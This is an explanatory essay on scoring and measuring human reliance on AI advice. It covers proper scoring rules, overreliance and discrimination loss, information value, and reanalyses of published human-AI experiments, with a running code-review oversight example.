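|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (equal costs) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | None |
| Ten to one | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.384 | 20% |
| Quadratic | 0.160 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 10% |
| Logarithmic | 0.500 | 0.309 | 0.277 | 10% |

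Under a strictly proper scoring rule, any signal that changes an ideal observer's beliefs has some value, because there is always a possible decision-maker whose best choice depends on that change. If the score is based on a single decision, the signal has value only when it changes the best choice for that decision.

An evaluator who has a rough idea of the stakes can choose the weights accordingly. If a missed flaw is somewhere between 5 and 50 times as bad as a needless block, the relevant thresholds run from about 2% to 17%. Putting all the weight there gives a proper rule under which 40% and 90% get the same score. (A little weight everywhere else would make it strictly proper again.)

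### Why probabilities can be rescored and verdicts can't

When missing a flaw counts ten times as much as blocking a sound change, an ideal overseer with both signals blocks any change with more than a 9.1% chance of a flaw, which is 408 of every 1,000. If a researcher later grades those verdicts by accuracy, they are treating "block" as a judgment that the chance of a flaw is above 50%. The overseer then scores 76% and looks worse than one who merely followed the AI's flags, who scores 88%. If the researcher had said in advance that all mistakes counted equally, the ideal overseer would have approved the 168 changes with concern but no flag, and would also have scored 88%.

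If the overseer had stated probabilities, the researcher could have rescored them without this mistake and without asking the overseer again. A stated 14.3% implies "block" if wrongly approving is ten times as bad as wrongly blocking, and "approve" if the two errors are equally bad.

This is why Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers pay participants by the same rule they use to judge them. If participants state their beliefs under a strictly proper rule, however, researchers can apply a different rule afterwards. Absolute error is not strictly proper. If a study paid by absolute error and then judged by the quadratic rule, an overseer who believed 70% would do best to say 100%, and the researcher would report overconfidence that the payment rule had caused.

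In an experiment on guessing house prices, Guo and colleagues based participants' bonuses on squared error but measured improvement by percentage error. Someone who thinks a house is equally likely to sell for $100,000 or $200,000 should guess $150,000 to minimize expected squared error, but $100,000 to minimize expected percentage error. Since every group had the same incentive, the mismatch may not have affected which group improved most, but it makes the size of the improvements harder to interpret.

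Winkler argued that one payoff can both keep an assessor honest and evaluate them only if it is logarithmic, because the assessor and the person using the probabilities are in different situations. Winkler seems right, at least, that their situations differ, since an overseer paid for good probabilities isn't the one who suffers when flawed code is released. One sensible response is to collect probabilities under a strictly proper rule and then judge them by the payoff of the decision they are meant to inform.

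Paying overseers by the percentage scale from baseline to benchmark is also risky. Gneiting and Raftery warn that rescaling scores this way generally makes them improper, even when the original rule was proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that the rescaled score stays proper if the baseline comes from separate data, because the baseline is then a constant. If the baseline comes from the same cases the overseer is judging, honesty is guaranteed to be optimal only in the limit of a large sample. Researchers can avoid the problem by basing pay on the raw score and using the percentages only for analysis.

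Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that no proper rule that averages case-by-case scores can give all uninformed forecasts the same expected score. Always saying 20% is as uninformed as always saying 60%, but one will score better. They suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best uninformed forecast, which is the same standard as the no-information baseline.

Stated probabilities also have limits. Many people round to the nearest 10%, so beliefs of 6% and 12% may both be reported as 10%, even though they fall on opposite sides of the ten-to-one threshold. An overseer may also read more carefully when a real release depends on the answer than when filling in a percentage. Finally, an overseer can state a good probability and then choose the wrong action, which asking for both a probability and a verdict would reveal.

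### Comparing assistants when the stakes are unsettled

Sometimes nobody can say what the payoff is, or there are several. Guo and colleagues point out that doctors treat a missed diagnosis as a different loss in younger and older patients. They therefore test for Blackwell's ordering, in which one assistant ranks above another only if the first is at least as valuable under every possible payoff.

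For a yes-or-no state, an analyst can check whether one assistant gives at least as high a benchmark as another for every payoff by comparing them only at the thresholds between 0 and 1. This works because every decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule, and every proper rule is a mixture of thresholds. If the first assistant's benchmark is at least as high at every threshold, it is also at least as high for every mixture of thresholds, and therefore for every payoff.

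Blackwell also considered a weaker comparison that covers only problems with a limited number of actions, and proved that it is equivalent to the full ordering when there are two states. Choices between two actions, such as approving and blocking, are therefore enough for the check.

For oversight, the check should compare what each assistant adds to the human's own judgment. Guo and colleagues did this for chest X-rays by adding each model to the radiologists' reports. One model came first at every threshold, and another always came last. The differences were slight under the quadratic rule, so a hospital would want margins of error at the thresholds it cared about before treating the ranking as settled.

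Often neither of two assistants is better in every case. Suppose the code-review team could replace its AI reviewer with one that flags 70% of flawed changes instead of 80%, but only 2.5% of sound ones instead of 10%. As before, the AI's flags and the overseer's reading are independent given the state.

| Best achievable loss with the overseer's reading | Original AI | Quieter AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 0.120 | 0.080 |
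| Three to one | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Ten to one | 0.384 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic rule | 0.082 | 0.069 |
| Logarithmic rule | 0.277 | 0.250 |

The quieter AI is at least as good as the original when a missed flaw is less than three times as bad as a needless block. Above that ratio, the original is at least as good as the quieter AI, so choosing between them requires knowing the stakes. A team that used accuracy, the quadratic rule or the logarithmic rule would choose the quieter AI, which would be a mistake if a missed flaw were ten times as bad as a needless block.

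The check is still useful here because the team only has to agree on whether a missed flaw is more than 3 times as bad as a needless block. Whether it is 8 or 20 times as bad doesn't affect the choice.

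## When does following the AI count as overreliance?

Even an informative assistant can do harm if the overseer follows it too readily. Researchers call this overreliance and usually define it by how each case turned out. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025), the term commonly means adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to a system when that is undesirable. One of the paper's examples is a programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains a security hole.

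Experiments mostly measure overreliance as accepting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who get advice from AI. Thirteen reported how often participants accepted wrong advice, and eight reported underreliance, which is rejecting advice that was right. By these measures, people should follow the AI exactly when it is right, which they could do reliably only if they already knew the answers.

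### Blaming the overseer for bad luck

In the code-review example, where a missed flaw loses 10 and a needless block loses 1, an overseer with two signals, the AI's advice and their own reading, gets the lowest possible expected loss by blocking a change whenever either one indicates a flaw. This overseer still has an overreliance rate of 80% by the usual definition, because they follow the AI on 96 of the 120 changes in every 1,000 that it gets wrong. They also count as underreliant, because they reject its advice on 144 changes that it gets right.

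Most of the supposed overreliance comes from 64 sound changes that the AI flagged but the overseer had no worries about. The AI also flagged 64 flawed changes that the overseer had no worries about, so the overseer couldn't have used either signal to tell the two groups apart.

In their 2024 paper on measuring reliance, Guo and colleagues credit Fok and Weld with the terms "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be correct, and "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the AI or the human could be expected to do better. Guo and colleagues also object that the usual definition is all or nothing. It treats accepting wrong advice when the human was far more likely to be right the same as accepting it when the two were about equally likely to be right, although the first mistake is clearly worse.

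### When the cure is more deference

The usual definition can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose an overseer sides with the AI in three quarters of their disagreements, but picks those cases at random. This overseer makes 150 mistakes per 1,000 changes, accepting wrong advice in 98 and rejecting correct advice in 52. An analyst would probably report overreliance as the main problem and recommend a warning about trusting the AI.

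If the warning worked and the overseer began siding with the AI only half the time, they would make 180 mistakes and their average loss would rise from 0.6 to 0.72. If they ignored the warning and always followed the AI, they would make 120 mistakes and their average loss would fall to 0.48.

Guo and colleagues find this contradiction in published experiments. When a team does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, that suggests the human should have followed the AI more. But when researchers sort the team's mistakes by the usual definition, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice. This can happen when the AI is usually right, because a person who follows it most of the time has many chances to accept its errors and relatively few to reject its good advice.

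### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo and colleagues replace the single notion of overreliance with separate measures of how often the overseer sides with the AI and how well they choose the cases. They look only at disagreements, because siding with the AI has no clear meaning when the human has already reached the same conclusion. Let R be the rational benchmark, B the overseer's actual average payoff, and Δ the gap between the benchmark and the better-of-two baseline. Their definitions are then:

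- Reliance level: γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ human's)
- Appropriate reliance level: the γ of an ideal decision-maker
- Mis-reliant benchmark: Rᵐ(γ), the highest expected payoff anyone could get while siding with the AI at level γ
- Reliance loss: (R − Rᵐ) / Δ
- Discrimination loss: (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Overreliance now means a reliance level above the appropriate one, and underreliance a level below it. To estimate the mis-reliant benchmark from an experiment, the analyst ranks one participant's cases by how much better the AI's recommendation is expected to do than the human's. An imaginary decision-maker with the participant's reliance level then accepts the AI's recommendation exactly as often as the participant did, but always in the highest-ranked cases.

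In the code-review example, the AI and the overseer disagree on 296 of every 1,000 changes, or 29.6%. The AI alone flags 128 of these, and the overseer alone flags the other 168. Since it is best to block all 296, following the AI is the right choice on the 128 that it flags, so the appropriate reliance level is 128 out of 296, or 43%.

The table gives the losses per change, before dividing by Δ, which is 0.096 here.

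| Overseer | Reliance level | Total loss | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks if either objects (ideal) | 43% | 0.384 | 0 | 0 |
| Follower (always follows the AI) | 100% | 0.48 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Sides with the AI in a random 75% of disagreements | 75% | 0.6 | 0.054 | 0.162 |
| Sides with the AI in a random 43% of disagreements | 43% | 0.752 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Own reading only | 0% | 0.96 | 0.576 | 0 |
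| Confirmer (blocks only if both object) | 57% | 1.056 | 0.023 | 0.649 |

The follower has only reliance loss, because someone who always sides with the AI never has to choose which cases to side with it in. The overseer who sides with it at exactly the right rate but in random cases has only discrimination loss, and does much worse than the follower. The confirmer's rate is also not far from ideal, but they side with the AI in almost exactly the wrong cases. They overrule the AI when it objects to a change and accept its view when it has missed something that worried them.

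Guo and colleagues measure these losses in payoffs because the distance from the appropriate reliance level can be misleading. If neither the AI nor the human knows anything, for example, every reliance level is equally good. In the code review, relying on the AI too little is much worse than relying on it too much. The expected loss rises by about 0.57 for each extra time an ideal chooser sides with the AI beyond the appropriate level, and by 4.5 for each time they fall short of it.

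The appropriate level of reliance also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds were equally bad, any level from 57% to 100% could achieve the benchmark, and the follower would no longer be over-relying. So a researcher who says people over-relied on an AI is also making a claim about payoffs, even if the paper doesn't state any.

The new definition sets the appropriate level of reliance for an overseer who can tell when to follow the AI. An overseer who can't does best to follow it every time, since that reduces the loss from 0.752 to 0.48. By the formal definition, though, this overseer would move from perfect reliance to overreliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that people should always follow an AI whose errors have no detectable pattern if it does better than the human on average. The reliance level is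 therefore a poor guide to what an overseer should change unless the analyst also looks at discrimination loss.

Discrimination loss can also fall when a person gets no better at telling good advice from bad. When the random chooser's reliance level rises from 43% to 75%, the loss falls from 0.368 to 0.162, and at 100% it is zero, because someone who defers more has fewer ways to choose badly. A drop in discrimination loss is therefore good evidence of better discrimination only if the reliance level has stayed about the same.

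### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to data from three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, participants read hotel reviews, half of them deceptive, and judged whether each was genuine. The reanalysis covers the five groups who saw the AI's verdict. One group saw only the verdict, and each of the other four also saw either example reviews, a heatmap highlighting words in the review, a random heatmap, or a statement of the AI's accuracy. Lai and Tan had concluded that people performed better, and accepted the AI's verdict more often, when the AI gave them more information.

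All five groups did worse than the AI alone. Even an ideal decision-maker with access to the human judgments would have done only slightly better than the AI, so humans had little to add. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity. This seems right, and it changes how one should read the original finding, because in a task like this almost anything that makes people defer more to the AI will improve their decisions.

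The group that saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as the group that saw the genuine heatmap, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognize when the AI was the better judge. This explanation is somewhat doubtful because the figure was the same for every review. It could help people weigh the AI's verdict against their own confidence, but it couldn't by itself distinguish one review from another. Lai and Tan found that this group accepted the AI's verdict most often, so part of the difference in discrimination loss may reflect greater deference.

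Bansal and colleagues gave complementarity a better chance by choosing an AI about as accurate as the participants. The reanalysis covers multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants saw the AI's answer with no explanation, with an explanation of its top answer, with explanations of its top two answers, or with a mixture of the last two. The teams did better than either the humans or the AI alone, but explanations did not detectably improve their performance. Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance.

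Guo and colleagues found that participants sided with the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this made little difference to their payoffs. Reliance loss was a small part of the total loss in every group, and most of the total came from siding with the AI on the wrong questions. Participants also captured only a small part of the possible improvement over the better-of-two baseline. Warning them to trust the AI less would have helped little, and telling them to defer every time would have made things worse because they were already beating the AI. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that show where the AI is likely to fail, rather than ones that only describe how it reached its answer.

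In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to judge whether a defendant would be re-arrested, based on a profile that included the current charge and criminal history. Participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction. The anchoring group saw the AI's recommendation together with the question. The other group made a prediction first, then saw the recommendation and could revise. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups.

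The reanalysis did find that people who judged first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Judging first seems to have brought the rate at which they followed the AI closer to the ideal without helping them choose when to follow it.

Guo and colleagues also report that participants did better on the probabilities than on the yes-or-no predictions. However, the researchers scored both with the quadratic rule, under which even an ideal person scores worse when forced to answer yes or no. Comparing aided with unaided judgment within each kind of answer is more informative. AI assistance improved the probabilities but did not clearly improve the yes-or-no predictions.

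The framework also fits probability estimates imperfectly. Someone who first says 30%, sees the AI's 70% and settles on 50% has neither kept their own answer nor adopted the AI's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions would need extending to cover such answers.

### How much depends on the benchmark

The main figures in these reanalyses use the overfitted upper bound on the benchmark. For the LSAT questions, this is like giving an ideal decision-maker the answer key and letting them choose between the human's answer and the AI's. Participants had no answer key, so some of their measured discrimination loss may have been unavoidable.

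This method brings back the hindsight that the new definition was supposed to remove. If an analyst used it on the code-review example and treated each change as unique, the appropriate reliance level would rise from 43% to 70%, because the AI turns out to be right in 208 of the 296 disagreements. The best possible overseer would then appear to have a reliance loss of 0.08 and a discrimination loss of 0.128. If nothing else in the code could help the overseer decide, both losses would be spurious.

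Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a benchmark based on groups of similar cases, which errs in the other direction. For LSAT questions, they still found modest reliance loss, considerable room for improvement, and discrimination loss as the main source of loss. For hotel reviews, the AI alone still did better than every assisted group and only slightly worse than the benchmark.

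The result on re-arrest is less secure. Guo and colleagues write that the second analysis supports all their conclusions, but they describe the anchoring group as having the better reliance loss, which is the opposite of what they report in the main text. This may be a slip in the wording. Until somebody clears it up, the claim that judging first improved reliance in this experiment deserves less weight than the finding about LSAT questions.

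### Two rival measures

Schemmer and colleagues also restrict their measure to disagreements. They care whether the AI talked somebody out of a correct answer or merely confirmed a mistake the person would have made anyway. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates their two formulas, which in words are:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the human was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the human switched to the right answer
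- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the human was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the human kept the right answer

Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies took this approach, while another 10 followed the older practice of counting all accepted wrong advice as overreliance. The remaining two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that classifies the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental.

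Two numbers are more informative than a single overreliance rate, but they don't settle what to do when they move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Whether examples are worth adding depends on how often each situation arises and how much each kind of mistake matters, which neither number measures.

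*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) instead defines overreliance as accepting a larger share of the AI's recommendations than the share that are correct. If 7 of an AI's 10 recommendations are correct and someone accepts 8, at least one of those 8 must be wrong. The framework requires only the AI's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that people accept (adherence), and the accuracy of the final decisions.

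Any level of adherence allows a range of outcomes. Someone who accepts 7 of that AI's 10 recommendations could be right every time or only 4 times, depending on which 7 they accept. Schoeffer and colleagues define the quality of reliance, Q, as where the outcome falls in this range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. They also show that people who accept too few recommendations can't beat the AI. For example, if the AI is 90% accurate, the team will be less accurate than the AI whenever adherence is below 80%.

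This is partly why a change in accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance, as usually defined, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on adherence didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The study warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

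A person can also beat the AI by luck, which can be mistaken for skill. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on 7 of 10 cases, someone who accepts 7 of its recommendations at random has an 18.3% chance of beating it. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and the person accepts 95 recommendations at random, the chance is still about 31%.

Both measures are based on whether answers were correct, so they have trouble with unequal stakes. Here is how they rate four of the code reviewers:

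| Overseer | Loss per change | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Adherence | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.384 | 31% | 27% | 83% | 0.20 |
| Follower | 0.48 | 100% | 0% | 100% | Undefined |
| Own reading only | 0.96 | 0% | 100% | 70% | 0.73 |
| Confirmer | 1.056 | 69% | 73% | 87% | 0.53 |

The confirmer scores better than the ideal overseer on both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures and on Q, even though its loss is nearly three times as large. Since the AI is right about 88% of changes, the confirmer's adherence also almost exactly matches the KIT framework's recommendation. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, these good scores would be less of a problem, because the confirmer would be making as few mistakes as anyone with those signals could expect to make.

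Schoeffer and colleagues do offer a version that weights accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice differently. This would not solve the problem in the code-review example, where wrong advice can be either to approve a flawed change or to block a sound one. The weighting treats these two mistakes alike, although their losses are very different.

Another problem with Q is that choosing at random doesn't always give the same score. With an AI that is 70% accurate, random choice gives an expected Q of 0.7 at 30% adherence but only 0.3 at 70%. Schoeffer and colleagues compare an experiment by Liu and colleagues, where Q was 0.29 and 0.22, with one of their own, where it was between 0.50 and 0.53. Random choice would have given about 0.33 in the first and 0.43 in the second. Participants in the second experiment did discriminate better, but the raw scores exaggerate the difference.

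### Why the overseer should judge first

To find a reliance level, an analyst has to know what the overseer would have decided without the AI. Final decisions don't show this, because an overseer in the code-review example who never looked at the AI's verdicts would still agree with 70% of them.

The published version of Guo and colleagues' framework therefore assumes that people make their own prediction before they see the AI's. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure at least once. Fogliato and colleagues' anchoring group did not judge first, so any "human recommendation" for that group has to be a stand-in, such as what unaided people said about the same defendant. The stand-in may not match what a participant in the group would have said, which is another reason to be cautious about the comparison.

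The KIT framework avoids this requirement. Schoeffer and colleagues see reason to avoid it because many real decisions don't begin with an independent human judgment, and people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. They also found, in data from an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, that judging first brought adherence closer to the AI's accuracy but slightly reduced the accuracy of the final decisions. Similarly, the main result of the re-arrest reanalysis was that people who judged first came closer to the right reliance level but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the AI.

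Recording a first judgment can therefore change the behaviour under study. If a code reviewer normally sees the AI's comments beside the code, an experiment that hides them until the reviewer reaches a verdict measures a somewhat different task. One compromise would be to ask for a first judgment on a random sample of code changes and leave the rest of the work as it is. The analyst could then estimate the reliance level from the sample, and compare final decisions between the two sets of code changes to check whether judging first altered them.

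## Why can informative AI help leave judgments no better, or worse?

An ideal decision maker can ignore any signal, so extra information never makes their decisions worse on average. Real overseers sometimes do get worse when an informative AI joins in. Amin and colleagues explain how by splitting the benefit of AI help into two parts:

Realised benefit = marginal value of AI help − penalty for misusing it

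The marginal value of the AI's signal is how much it raises the best achievable payoff above what the overseer's own information allows. The behavioural penalty, as Amin and colleagues call it, is how far the assisted overseer falls short of the best payoff achievable with the signal. Assistance makes judgments worse when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

In the code-review example, a missed flaw loses 10 and a needless block loses 1. The lowest achievable loss is 0.8 with the overseer's reading alone and 0.384 with the AI's flag added, so the AI's marginal value is 0.416. The follower, who always does what the AI recommends, loses 0.48, which is a penalty of 0.096 relative to 0.384 and a benefit of 0.32 relative to 0.8. The confirmer has the same information but blocks only when both they and the AI object. They lose 1.056, so their penalty is 0.672 and their benefit is −0.256.

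Amin and colleagues prove that under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, the penalty is the average distance between the overseer's answer and the ideal one. Under the quadratic rule, that distance is the squared difference between the two probabilities, so if the evidence supports 50% and the overseer says 70%, the expected penalty is 0.04.

The formula generously assumes that unaided people make perfect use of their own information. The unaided code reviewer loses 0.96 rather than 0.8, so they already have a penalty of 0.16 without AI. An experiment that compares assisted with unassisted people therefore measures the marginal value minus the *change* in the penalty. If this reviewer becomes a follower, their loss falls by 0.48, which is more than the AI's marginal value, because following the AI also stops them misusing their own reading. Help with no marginal value can therefore still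 improve judgments by reducing the penalty.

### When an AI is worth more to someone who already knows something

Economists call two signals complements when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes when they are worth less. If the AI's signal and the overseer's own are complements, the AI's marginal value to the overseer exceeds its stand-alone value, which is its value to somebody with no other information. If they are substitutes, its marginal value is lower than its stand-alone value.

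Suppose one file in a program records distances in metres or feet, another file reads them as metres or feet, and a change is flawed exactly when the units differ. The overseer has access only to the first file's unit, and the AI only to the second's. If each unit is equally likely, neither alone can do better than guess, but together they can always tell whether the change is flawed. At the other extreme, an AI that only repeats what the overseer has already noticed adds nothing. Amin and colleagues show that the ratio of marginal to stand-alone value can be any number from zero upwards.

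The same two signals can also be complements under one payoff and substitutes under another. At ten to one, the AI's flag in the code-review example is worth 0.32 by itself and 0.416 to someone with the reading. The signals are complements here because a worrying reading is enough to block a change the AI has passed, whereas the reading by itself never changes the decision and is worth nothing. Under the quadratic rule, the flag is worth 0.069 by itself and only 0.058 to someone with the reading, because the rule rewards every reduction in uncertainty and the reading has already removed some.

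### Estimating marginal value from recorded decisions

Outside such examples, nobody knows exactly what an overseer knows. In their 2025 paper on information complementarities, Guo and colleagues use people's unaided decisions as a stand-in. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect cases with the AI's prediction, the person's unaided decision and the true state.
2. Train one model to predict the state from the person's decision and the AI's prediction together, and a second model to predict it from the person's decision alone.
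3. For each case, find the best action according to each model's probability.
4. Score both actions by how the case turned out, subtract the second score from the first, and average over all cases.

The result is the *agent-complementary information value* (ACIV). For an overseer who blocks every change that worries them, ACIV would be 0.416, the marginal value calculated above.

The second model treats the person's decision as evidence about the state, so the method measures what people know, even if they use it badly. Someone whose decisions were always wrong would count as perfectly informed, because an ideal reader would reverse them. A low ACIV can therefore mean either that the AI's prediction is uninformative or that the person's decisions already reflect the information in it.

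The method gives the wrong value when an overseer's decisions don't reveal what the overseer knows. For example, if an overseer working alone blocks everything, the ACIV of the AI's flag would be 0.32, which is too low. When the AI's information and the overseer's are substitutes, the ACIV is too high, which makes the AI look more useful than it was. Under the quadratic rule, the ACIV would be 0.069 instead of 0.058 if the recorded decisions didn't reveal the reading.

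The estimated value of information also depends on the choice of predictive model. Guo and colleagues estimated this value for a set of chest X-rays with three standard methods and got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108. They also prove a limit on how far poor calibration can make an estimate fall short. For the highest estimate, the limit is about 0.05, nearly half the estimate itself.

Guo and colleagues also define an *instance-level* version, ILIV, which gives the value of one realization of a signal. In the code-review example, a flag has an ILIV of zero because the best policy without the AI, at ten to one, is already to block everything. All the value comes from the changes that the AI passes, where its verdict saves 0.547 per change on average. ILIV can also measure the effect of misinformation. If someone told this ideal overseer that the AI had passed a change it had flagged, the ILIV would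 be −2.4.

### Two equally accurate house-price models

Guo and colleagues tested whether marginal value predicts how much an AI helps. They asked 421 people in the United States to each guess the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features. The participants then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's predictions.

The researchers disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, by calling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaling their values. One AI model used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could interpret. The two models' average errors were nearly equal, at 14.30% and 14.51%, but the first had a marginal value of 4.61 percentage points of error and the second had 2.00.

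Participants saw no explanation, a SHAP explanation, or a SHAP explanation with some features highlighted. SHAP, a common method, credits each feature with its average contribution to a prediction. The highlights came from a variant, ILIV-SHAP, which credits each feature with its contribution to the value the prediction adds beyond human guesses.

| Reduction in error, in percentage points (95% interval) | Higher marginal value | Lower marginal value |
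|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) |
| SHAP | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) |
| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |
| All participants | 6.24 (5.99 to 6.50) | 5.96 (5.68 to 6.24) |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the model with more complementary information helped people more, but the evidence is thin. The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.555), and in the two groups without highlights, the model with less complementary information did slightly better.

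The second model had a marginal value of only 2 points but reduced people's errors by about 6, so most of that improvement seems to have come from correcting poor use of features that people could already see, which either model could do.

The highlights have better support. With the first model, they reduced error more than SHAP alone did (p = 0.002). But these p-values match a calculation that treats each participant's 12 guesses as independent, and one person's guesses tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. With the second model, the group that saw highlights improved least, perhaps because the highlights led people to give extra weight to features they had already considered.

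Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they built complementarity into the experiment as a proof of concept. They disguised two features so that one AI could use information that people couldn't. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a real assistant has information that its overseer lacks.

Guo and colleagues also examined an existing dataset in which 1,088 people made predictions in four tasks before and after seeing AI advice. The marginal value of the advice was highest for judging art (0.177), followed by sarcasm (0.163), census data (0.115) and cities (0.092). The reductions in squared error, in the same order, were 0.058, 0.037, 0.014 and 0.034. They see a match between marginal value and error reduction here too, and the art and sarcasm results fit. But the advice about cities reduced error more than twice as much as the advice about census data, despite having the lowest marginal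 value.

### X-rays and deepfakes

Guo and colleagues used chest X-rays to study only whether AI models *could* help radiologists. The state was whether a patient had a heart problem, according to two blood tests. The human signal was the radiologist's written report, which software had reduced to positive, negative or uncertain. Each of the five models provided at least 20% of the total available information value beyond what the reports contained. The reports also contained information that each model lacked.

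That makes a good case for trying AI assistance, but no radiologist in this analysis saw an AI prediction. The analysis also reduces each report to one of three labels, which discards much of what the radiologist wrote, so some of the information the AI seems to add may already have been in the report.

The deepfake analysis shows what people did with the AI's information. In an experiment by Groh and colleagues, 5,524 people stated the probability that a video was fake, then saw the prediction of an AI with an accuracy of about 65% and could revise their answer. Guo and colleagues calculated how much of the total available information value each set of answers contained:

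- AI predictions: about 65%
- People without help: about 15%
- People with the AI's predictions: about 30%

If everyone had copied the AI's probability, the assisted answers would also have contained about 65% of the information. People doubled the information in their answers, to 30%, but that was still less than half of what the AI had given them. The 30% may also overstate how well people did, because it measures what an ideal reader could extract from their answers, and the answers themselves may have scored lower.

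*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) examined which features of the videos people failed to use. A flickering face had the most unused value for people and the least for the AI. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the unused value only a little, so people could still have gained a lot by looking for flicker themselves.

In the 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues interpret this as people relying on the AI's predictions without processing the information in them. That can't be the full explanation, because people who simply relied on the predictions would have kept that information. It seems more likely that they mixed the predictions with their own much noisier impressions.

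### What can an explanation add?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that explaining a prediction does not help a rational agent if the explanation depends only on things the agent can already see. This matters because explanation is an obvious remedy when people don't absorb what is behind a prediction.

Suppose an overseer has the code and the AI's verdict, and a fixed procedure turns these into an explanation. An ideal overseer could run the same procedure, so receiving its output can't change their beliefs. In Blackwell's terms, the explanation is at best as informative as the material it came from. For the same reason, an ideal overseer who sees everything the AI used as input gains nothing from the AI's verdict.

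Nobody reads code like that, of course. An explanation that directs a tired reviewer to line 212 may help them find an error that was in front of them all along. In terms of the decomposition, it has no marginal value but reduces the penalty. Anyone who expects explanations to help is therefore assuming that people fail to extract everything from what they see. (A search result that the overseer has never seen is different, because it can add information about the state.)

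Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose measuring three quantities:

- Theoretic value: the best achievable payoff with all the visible information, minus the payoff with none. It is the same for every explanation and can be calculated before any experiment.
- Human-complementary value: the best achievable payoff with all the visible information, minus the best payoff an ideal agent could get from people's unaided decisions.
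- Behavioural value: the average change in people's payoff when an experimenter gives them the explanation.

If the theoretic value is small, explanations can't help much with the task. The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value only if people without the explanation were doing worse than the best fixed action. In that case, telling them the base rate might have helped as much.

The paper applies this to two older experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of deceptive hotel reviews, heatmaps that highlighted relevant words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and example reviews raised it by 8 points (4 to 11). Heatmaps that highlighted words at random still raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Because random highlights contain no information about a review, much of the benefit probably came from people deferring more to the AI, which was more accurate than they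 were.

In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own judgments contained, and their measured effects ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. An analysis of people's unaided judgments could have predicted this disappointing result before anyone tested the explanations.

The paper also simulates an audit of an AI model, with a language model standing in for the human judge. The judge had to decide whether the audited model's training data had included toxic comments, using one to five features extracted from that model's internal activity. An ideal judge gained nothing from more than three features. The language model was still improving at five, but was only 4 percentage points more accurate than without any features, so it left much of the available information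 unused. This result is only a hint about human auditors.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree. Telling people that the AI is often wrong doesn't let them verify any particular answer, but it may still improve their decisions by making them rely more on their own knowledge.

### Counting the same evidence twice

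Much of the misuse in Amin and colleagues' model comes from *correlation neglect*, which means treating two signals as independent when they share evidence.

Suppose an overseer thinks a change is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and will approve it only if the chance that it is sound reaches 90%, which is the right threshold if a missed flaw is nine times as bad as a needless block. They read a test log whose results are four times as likely for a sound change as for a flawed one. The odds that the change is sound rise from 1:1 to 4:1, an 80% chance, so the overseer is inclined to block it.

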